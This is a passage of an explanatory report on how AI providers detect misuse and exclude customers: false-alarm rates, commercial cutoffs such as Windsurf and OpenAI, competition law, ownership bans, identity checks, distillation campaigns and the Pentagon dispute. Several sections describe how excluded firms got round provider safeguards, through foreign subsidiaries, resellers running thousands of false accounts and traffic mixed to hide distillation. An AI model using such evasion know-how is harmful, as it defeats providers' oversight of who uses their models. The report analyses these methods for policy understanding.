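The insurer's audit log can fill some of these gaps. It may show that the key belonged to a program that was switched off that night, or that the requests came from an address no employee uses. Either would suggest that the key was stolen. But the insurer controls the log and has a motive to edit it, so a court or the hospital may not accept it as the only evidence. The log will be more credible if the insurer immediately copies every entry to a system its own administrators can't change. The log should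 also include the provider's ID for each request, so that investigators can match the two sets of records.

A missing record is often weak evidence that a conversation never took place. Under Private Safety Processing, the record may be missing only because no filter referred the conversation and no sampling rule selected it. Under Anthropic's default, an investigator looking for a conversation six weeks later will find it only if Anthropic's systems flagged it or Anthropic had a legal duty to keep it. A company that expects to investigate incidents should therefore keep its own audit logs for much longer than 30 days.

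Anthropic's log of its reviewers' access can help show whether an employee opened a customer's conversation, which matters if confidential material leaks, but it does not help identify who attacked the hospital.

Keeping more records also has legal risks. In a copyright suit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never had their data. The Batch's article notes that neither company has addressed whether a court order in a suit against the provider could cover logs in a customer's own storage.

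### Why most alarms can be false

Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people misusing the model. Its system flags 95% of those 100 accounts, or 95, and 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,095 flagged accounts belong to people misusing the model.

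To get this share, divide the misusers the system catches by all the accounts it flags. The result depends heavily on how often the system flags innocent people:

| Innocent accounts flagged | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged, in number | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.0005% | 95 | about 5 | 95% |

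If the false-positive rate were ten times lower, about half the flags would still be wrong. For 95% of them to be right, the system could flag only one innocent account in 200,000. The rarity of misuse matters as much as the quality of the system. If 1,000 accounts were misusing the model instead of 100, 49% of the flags from the same system in the first row would be right.

These rates also have to cover a stated period. If the system flagged a random 0.1% of innocent accounts every day, it would flag almost 30,000 of them at least once in 30 days. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, those whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security testers.

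If the provider in the first row automatically suspended every flagged account, it would shut out more than ten innocent customers for each misuser. Suspending them all could still be right if the average misuser would do more than about ten times the damage that a wrongly suspended customer suffers. That might be true for attacks on hospitals, but it's hard to defend for spam.

The provider can improve the balance by making the automatic step less harmful. Blocking one request or asking the user to sign in again delays an honest customer by a few minutes. A fresh sign-in is particularly useful against stolen keys, because the owner can pass it and the thief usually can't. Suspending a whole company is much more disruptive, because one flag can then stop the work of thousands of people.

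Before taking that step, the provider should have a second piece of evidence. Suppose a reviewer reads the conversations from all 1,095 flagged accounts, confirms 95% of the misusers and wrongly judges 1% of the innocent users to be misusers. About 90 misusers' accounts and 10 innocent users' accounts would remain flagged, so the share of correct flags would rise from 9% to 90%. At half an hour per account, the review would take about 550 hours, which is manageable for a large provider. The calculation assumes that the reviewer doesn't repeat the software's mistakes.

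Anthropic's default lets its own reviewers do that second check. The newer schemes, Private Safety Processing and EFS, protect privacy by letting only the customer read the conversations. The drawback is that the provider has to either rely on the customer's account of them or suspend the customer based on an alert. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had explained little about false alarms. Neither system's launch announcement gives a false-alarm rate, so customers can't tell which row of the table applies to them.

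A customer can choose to share the conversations to clear its name, and a provider might reasonably become more suspicious of one that refuses. But a law firm may refuse because the conversations contain a client's secrets, and it would then risk suspension for honoring a duty of confidentiality unrelated to the alert.

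## Cutting off competitors: Windsurf and OpenAI lose access to Claude

Providers also cut off customers for commercial reasons. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool maker, and then ended OpenAI's API access. It accused neither company of an attack. OpenAI was a competitor, and the press was reporting that it would soon own Windsurf.

### Windsurf

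Windsurf's editor lets programmers choose an AI model to write or change their code. In early June, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was cutting nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of 3.7 that reasons at length before answering. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition, another coding company, bought the company. Windsurf had told Anthropic that it wanted to keep recommending Claude and would pay for the capacity.

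Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It removed the three models from its free plan and trials, and let those users enter a secret key from their own Anthropic account. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the editor by a quarter. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, had been available in Windsurf only to people with their own key, and the company was already losing customers because of this. The American Bazaar reports that Ronald Mannak, a startup founder, had moved to Cursor, a rival editor, because Claude 4 was easier to use there.

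At a conference a few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the expected purchase was the main reason for the cutoff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He added that computing capacity was limited and that Anthropic wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

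Anthropic didn't publicly cite a contract clause for the cut. Its standard terms, in the version dated two weeks later, require 30 days' notice, but that requirement may not have applied, because Windsurf may have negotiated its own contract and Anthropic reduced the supply without ending it. The standard terms don't guarantee any customer a particular amount of capacity. They also exclude compensation for lost profits and the cost of finding a substitute, which probably made up most of Windsurf's loss. A customer in its position could therefore prove a breach and still recover little.

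OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition bought Windsurf. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic probably hadn't solved its capacity problem in six weeks, so the timing supports Kaplan's account that Anthropic cut Windsurf off mainly because OpenAI was planning to buy it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI already had access to Claude through the API when Kaplan called it odd to sell Claude to the company. Anthropic revoked that access on 29 July. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, quoting a WIRED report, says Anthropic told OpenAI it had broken the terms of service. The report mentions no advance warning. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. He relied on a clause that bars customers from using Claude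 to build a competing product.

OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude's answers with those of its own models in coding, writing and safety. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI called this "industry standard" and the decision to cut off its access "disappointing". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) also describes OpenAI's use of Claude as testing rather than training. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

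This exception is sensible, because the public benefits when developers check each other's models. But its limits are hard to enforce. If OpenAI compares its model with Claude on a thousand coding tasks, it learns where its own model is worse and can train the model on similar tasks. Anthropic would have a stronger complaint if engineers had used Claude Code to write parts of OpenAI's products, but Nulty's statement didn't describe what they had built.

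The cut-off did OpenAI little visible harm. It had its own models to work with, and it released GPT-5 about a week later.

### What the contracts forbid

Under Anthropic's standard terms, customers may not use its services to build a competing product or service, which includes training competing models. They also may not resell access without approval, reverse engineer the services, or help someone else do any of these things.

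In their 2025 developer terms, OpenAI and Google used narrower clauses that mainly cover models, while Anthropic's also covers products. OpenAI banned using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with an exception for some internal tools, such as software that sorts data into categories. Google banned using its Gemini API to develop models that compete with it. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, a strict reading of its clause could cover any company that builds a coding editor on Claude. Anthropic supplies Cursor, so it plainly doesn't apply the clause to every editor, but companies like Cursor depend on its continued approval.

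Courts might not enforce these bans. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably own no copyright in their models' outputs, and some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material copyright doesn't protect. Anthropic's own terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that never accepted the terms can train on Claude's answers it finds posted online without breaching them. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction in court against a customer who broke such terms, though they noted that some developers had suspended accounts.

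A provider can suspend an account without a court first finding the clause valid. The customer then has to bear the cost of challenging the suspension.

### xAI and Cursor in 2026

In January 2026, engineers at Elon Musk's xAI found that they could no longer use Claude through Cursor. According to Storyboard18, co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Anthropic seemed to be enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. "We will take a hit on productivity," he wrote, but he thought it would force xAI to develop its own coding tools. The Information later reported that xAI had spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* adds that the engineers kept doing this after the ban, through personal accounts and an intermediary. If the report is right, Anthropic had good reason to revoke access.

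OpenAI used the same power after SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. A change-of-control clause in their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a new owner took over Cursor. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract after Musk bought Twitter, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

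Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own keys or through a cloud company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the loss would hurt Cursor less than it would have in June because its new owner had its own frontier model.

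OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies didn't disclose the price.

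Cursor had about eleven weeks to prepare or negotiate, and Windsurf had less than one. Cursor's new owner was also a far more powerful customer than Windsurf.

### The provider's case and the customer's

Anthropic's claim that capacity was scarce is believable, and scarcity can explain some reduction in supply, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes Amodei as saying in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen something closer to eightyfold. A provider that can't serve everyone has to choose, and may reasonably prefer customers who are likely to stay. But Anthropic let Windsurf's users keep using Claude with their own API keys, and those requests needed Anthropic's computers too.

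The risk of copying is a better reason. A coding editor handles its users' requests and the model's answers, so if OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it might have gained a large collection of Claude's work to learn from. The reported copying at xAI suggests that this risk is real. Even without that risk, a company is normally free to choose its customers, and few would want to help a rival improve its product.

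Losing access to a model is a problem for a customer that has already built its product around it. Windsurf had tuned its editor, set its prices and promised its users a choice of models before it learned that it would lose access to Claude. Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code, and each user who left Windsurf to keep using Claude was a possible customer for it. Even a decision made honestly for safety or capacity reasons could therefore benefit Anthropic and hurt Windsurf.

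Anthropic was entitled to stop supplying a company that its main rival was about to own, but a week's notice was too short. It could have kept supplying the older models for two or three months, with a cap on use, and withheld new ones, which is roughly what OpenAI proposed for Cursor. The extra risk would have been small, because OpenAI hadn't yet bought Windsurf and already had its own access to Claude.

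Anthropic has also not always cut off companies owned by a rival. It kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought the company, and by then Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes an alliance based on computing power, distribution and competitive interests. Windsurf had much less to offer Anthropic.

### Refusal to supply in American law

American competition law generally lets even large companies choose their customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, but a refusal to supply counts as unfair only in unusual circumstances.

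The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Aspen Skiing*. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11%. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales its customers wanted without a convincing business reason.

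In *Trinko* (2004), the Court kept this exception narrow. It rejected a claim that Verizon, a telephone company, had given rivals poor access to its network. Verizon sold that access only because a telecommunications law required it to, so its reluctance was weak evidence that it wanted to crush competitors. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms.

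The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, gave three conditions in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The company must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable purpose must have been to give up short-term benefits for later profits from excluding competition, and it must already sell the product to similar customers.

Windsurf could probably have met the conditions on past dealings and similar customers, because Anthropic had supplied it before and still supplied Cursor. The purpose would be much harder to prove, because refusing Windsurf cost Anthropic nothing if it could sell the same scarce capacity to another customer. OpenAI's case would be weaker still, because Anthropic could point to a breach of contract.

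### Refusal to supply in EU law

EU law forbids companies to abuse a dominant market position. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher refused to deliver a smaller rival's paper through its home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal would be abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the rival and had no objective justification. Access also had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The rival could sell through shops or by post, and being too small to afford its own network did not make access indispensable.

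The Court took a different approach to Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused to make the system work with JuicePass, the energy company Enel's app for finding charging stations, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court ruled that such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform isn't indispensable. It's enough that the dominant company built the platform for others to use too, that access makes the app more attractive, and that the refusal hinders competition. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) stresses the contrast with *Bronner*, where the publisher had built its delivery network for itself.

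Google could have defended its refusal by showing that access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what Enel needed within a reasonable time, and could charge for it where appropriate.

A model's API looks more like Android Auto than a newspaper's delivery network, because providers build it for other companies' software. Windsurf could therefore argue that Claude made its editor more attractive, without claiming that it needed Claude to survive. But the Android Auto ruling concerned making an app work with a platform, and it is still unclear how far courts will extend it. An older case, *Commercial Solvents* (1974), may also help a customer. A dominant chemical supplier stopped selling an ingredient to a drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself, and the Court found that it had abused its dominant position. A provider that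 cuts off coding editors to promote its own would be doing something similar.

### The facts that would decide a case

| Fact | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's market position | It needs monopoly power, which courts rarely find below half the market | It needs dominance, which courts usually presume from half the market upwards |
| Earlier sales to the customer | Close to essential for the claim | Helpful, but not always necessary |
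| How much the customer needs the model | Affects which substitutes count when a court defines the market | Indispensable under *Bronner*; under *Android Auto*, the model need only make the product more attractive |
| The reason for the refusal | A genuine business reason will usually defeat the claim | The provider needs an objective justification, such as a security risk |

Windsurf would probably lose in both places because Anthropic's market position isn't strong enough. OpenAI and Google sold competing models, and Windsurf itself recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro as a strong alternative. The best evidence for Windsurf is a customer like Mannak, who changed editors to keep the model he wanted. If most programmers did the same, a court might treat Claude as having few real substitutes. OpenAI's 5% share of Cursor's traffic suggests that Cursor, at least, could have managed without OpenAI.

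A customer would have a serious case if one provider held most of the market for coding models and cut off independent code editors while promoting its own. The case would be stronger if the provider had spare capacity and the companies making those editors had offered to pay full price and accepted controls against copying. The provider would have a strong defence if it could prove that a customer had used its model's answers to train a competing model.

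Even a customer with a good case may win too late for the ruling to help. Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, and Italy's highest administrative court upheld the substance of the decision against Google only in October 2025, according to Conventus Law. A customer given a week's notice would have only days to persuade a court to keep the supply going while the case is decided.

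## Exclusion by country and owner, and the accounts that evade it

In June 2025, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI planned to buy the company. Three months later, Anthropic adopted a general rule on ownership, refusing companies controlled from China and other places it doesn't serve. Until then, it had excluded customers mainly by location, which a company could easily get around by using a foreign subsidiary.

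### How a provider excludes a country

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they support. By September 2025, companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

To apply such a list, a provider needs evidence of where a customer is. A request's IP address gives an approximate location, a payment card shows the country of the bank that issued it, and a phone number has a country code. OpenAI asks for a phone number before a customer creates an account's first API key, and blocks numbers from internet phone services, where people can get numbers for countries they have never visited.

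These checks stop someone who simply tries to sign up from Shanghai. People can get around them with a server abroad or a borrowed phone. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore passes them without a workaround, because its office, bank and phones are in Singapore.

### One firm, four possible owners

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tried to close that gap by announcing a ban on organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

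Take an imaginary software firm in Dublin whose staff and customers are all Irish. Whether it can use Claude depends on its shareholders.

| Who owns the Dublin firm | Can it use Claude? |
|---|---|
| A Shanghai company owns 60%, the founders 40% | No |
| A Shanghai company owns 40%, Irish investors 60% | Yes, unless the Shanghai company controls it in some other way |
| A Singapore company owns 60%, and a Shanghai company owns 80% of the Singapore company | Almost certainly not |
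| A Chinese citizen who lives in Dublin owns 100% | Yes |

The Shanghai company owns 80% of the Singapore company, which owns 60% of the Dublin firm, so its indirect share of the Dublin firm is 48%, below the threshold. But the Shanghai company can outvote the Singapore company's other shareholders, and the Singapore company can outvote the Dublin firm's. Anthropic didn't explain how it calculates indirect ownership, but its general wording about control would cover this firm under any method. The Chinese citizen's nationality makes no difference here, although nationality did matter under the US government's order of June 2026.

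Anthropic mainly argues that the law in countries like China can force a company to share data or help intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer. If so, the Dublin firm's good record gives little assurance, because the pressure would come through its parent. Anthropic also wanted to stop subsidiaries from distilling Claude or using it to compete with American and allied technology companies. That last aim is more about trade than safety, and it benefits Anthropic. But Anthropic also lost customers because of the ban. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions, so commercial advantage is probably not the whole explanation.

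Later reporting gives the security argument some support. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. Neither company offers its models in China, so the finding also shows that the exclusion did not stop these researchers from obtaining the models' answers.

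OpenAI blocked China in July 2024. Anthropic's later ban added the ownership test, but Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) wrongly called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Tobin wrote in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that Chinese programmers were unconcerned by OpenAI's block and turned to models with published weights, at first mostly Meta's.

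### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

To enforce ownership rules and bans, a provider has to find out who is behind an account and recognise banned people who return. An email address doesn't help much with either, so both companies have begun asking some ordinary customers for identity documents, separately from their vetting for security work.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced its identity check, which organisations must pass to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Rimjhim Singh reported in *Business Standard* that someone from the organisation must show a government ID from a country OpenAI supports, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may also ask for a selfie, business documents and a tax or registration number, and may compare them with official records. Persona runs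 these checks, as well as the identity checks for Daybreak.

Anthropic began verifying the identity of some Claude users in April 2026, also through Persona, and has since added checks on businesses. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three possible triggers: using certain capabilities, a routine "platform integrity" check, or another safety or compliance measure. An OpenAI customer is asked for verification when trying to use a particular model, but a Claude user may get the request during ordinary work and be unable to tell what prompted it.

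The user photographs a physical document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps both. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that Persona makes a template of the face's geometry, which counts as biometric data. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. It promises not to train models on them and lets Persona use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Persona has to delete the data within time limits that Anthropic sets, though Anthropic's help page doesn't give a number of days.

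Anthropic's separate age check involves much less data. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company Yoti runs the check, deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. This design would be hard to use for enforcing bans, because recognising a returning banned user requires some record of who they were.

### 25,000 accounts working together

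On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through false accounts. In June, in a letter to two US senators, it accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of the same. The table combines Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) with reports of the letter in Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

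| Company | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 with Moonshot and MiniMax | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Included above | Coding, data analysis, use of tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included above | Coding and use of tools |
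| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

The alleged Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Each account exchanged an average of about 26 messages a day with Claude, no more than many programmers do, so a cap on each account's use would hardly have slowed the campaign.

None of these companies could buy access openly. Anthropic found that the first three had used commercial resellers, which spread requests over many accounts with Anthropic and with the cloud companies that sell Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

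Like an attack split over many requests, a distillation campaign can be detected only by its pattern, in this case tens of thousands of similar requests from supposedly unrelated customers. Anthropic shares signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities because the same operators use several platforms.

Anthropic named the first three companies with "high confidence". It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and data attached to other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the records without publishing them. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Alibaba had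 no comment on the June letter.

### How much distillation explains

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory: the four that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the six had sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies objected that the reported $5.6 million training cost for which DeepSeek had become famous left out the true cost of the data it had taken from other models. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes them calling distillation "the critical core" of these companies'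 development.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones. It called the accusation groundless and a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had defended distillation similarly in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

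The ministry is right about distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But this doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts, which break Anthropic's terms however the customer uses the answers. The charge of a double standard is stronger against the word "theft", because music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. Chinese developers seem unsure where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. One person told Reuters that some had asked their industry regulator.

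Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's figures don't settle this. The 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek are a tiny amount of text compared with what a large model is trained on, though Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it had detected. A small collection can still be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. Few providers would notice 5,000 requests. But Alibaba's model was already capable, which fits the view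 that distillation supplements other work rather than replacing it. "Critical core" seems too strong for the public evidence, although the agencies may know more than they published.

Training on collected answers also takes advanced chips, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that Washington would further restrict China's access to them.

### What unofficial resellers sell

Many customers of unofficial resellers only want to use a model they can't get, or can't afford, from the provider. The reseller holds the accounts and passes on requests made through its own interface. The provider therefore sees the reseller's location and payment details, and the buyer can't tell which model is answering.

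*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, leaving any project that depended on them without a model.

The paper's abstract reports "identity verification failures in 45.83% of fingerprint tests". The identity being verified was the model's, not the customer's. The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match wasn't the model the reseller advertised.

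Some of those failures look like fraud. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights. But in four of the eleven cases, the match was a newer or larger model from the right company, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models two resellers sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, where a model that small should have done far worse. The identification test may have been wrong, or the resellers may have been switching between models.

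The method is fairly reliable. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms would explain at most about one of the eleven failures. But that trial covered only three kinds of substitution. The 45.83% figure also isn't an estimate for the whole market, because the researchers chose the three resellers for their popularity and range of models and tested them in late 2025.

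Buyers can get poor service even when the model is genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three resellers, but it scored only about 37% on medical exam questions through each of them, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. Price didn't predict how far accuracy fell.

A reseller can also read and store everything its customers send. Some resellers mix ordinary requests with those of a distillation campaign, so an honest buyer may help hide the campaign and may lose access when the provider finds it.

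### What the exclusions cost lawful users

The ownership rule didn't keep out determined companies. If Anthropic's account is right, the Alibaba campaign began more than seven months after the rule took effect. A Dublin firm with a Shanghai parent loses Claude at once if it declares that parent, but if it lies, it keeps access until somebody notices. The rule still has some value. It lets Anthropic close an account by showing who owns it, without proving misuse, and it pushes excluded companies towards resellers that may sell them a worse model.

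That seems a good reason to keep a firm under foreign control away from a model that can break into well-protected networks, but a much weaker reason to deny it help translating its website. Anthropic's announcement applies the ban to all its services and mentions no exemption for a subsidiary that can show it operates independently.

The case for identity checks is stronger. If every account had to show a different document, as OpenAI's 90-day rule requires of organisations, a campaign with 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 documents, and criminals would have to pay to buy or rent those identities. Deciding whom to check is difficult because, at 26 messages a day, the false accounts would look like ordinary users. A provider that checked only its heaviest users would therefore miss most of them. Checking everybody would mean collecting millions of passports and face images to find 25,000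 false accounts.

Some lawful users lack an accepted identity document. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether a Russian passport would rule someone out wherever they lived. If OpenAI applies its supported-country condition literally, a Russian engineer who has worked in Berlin for ten years could fail verification because of the passport. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but not expired, digital or temporary paper ones. This could exclude people waiting for a replacement passport, and some refugees.

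Others have valid documents and still fail verification. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another forum thread, describes a customer who was locked out after the system misread a document because of its language. The reply was that OpenAI didn't support second attempts and its support staff couldn't reset the check. The customer could keep using existing models and was locked out only of the newest ones. Anthropic's system is clearly better, because it allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting staff. Forum complaints can't show how often either system fails, because people who pass have no reason to post.

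In their September advisory, the US agencies suggested that providers send suspected distillers to less capable models without telling them, or limit the depth of the reasoning in their answers. Secrecy makes sense against a real campaign, since a ban only prompts the operators to open new accounts. But a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, perhaps a university laboratory that runs thousands of similar questions for an experiment. The laboratory could appeal a ban, but it wouldn't know that its answers had been weakened and might publish them as the real model's results.

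## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a customer that rejected the supplier's conditions

In the cases so far, a provider refused or restricted a customer, but in early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, rejected Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which put pressure on other customers to drop Claude too.

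### Two uses that Anthropic excluded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

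Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

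Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. A promise to stay within the law didn't reassure him, because some uses might be lawful only because Congress hadn't foreseen them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to use AI for either purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide how the military could use Claude.

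On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

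Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. Michael still kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, he wrote in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

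### What a supply chain risk is

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems without the usual procedure for excluding a contractor. Hegseth issued two designations, each under a different law.

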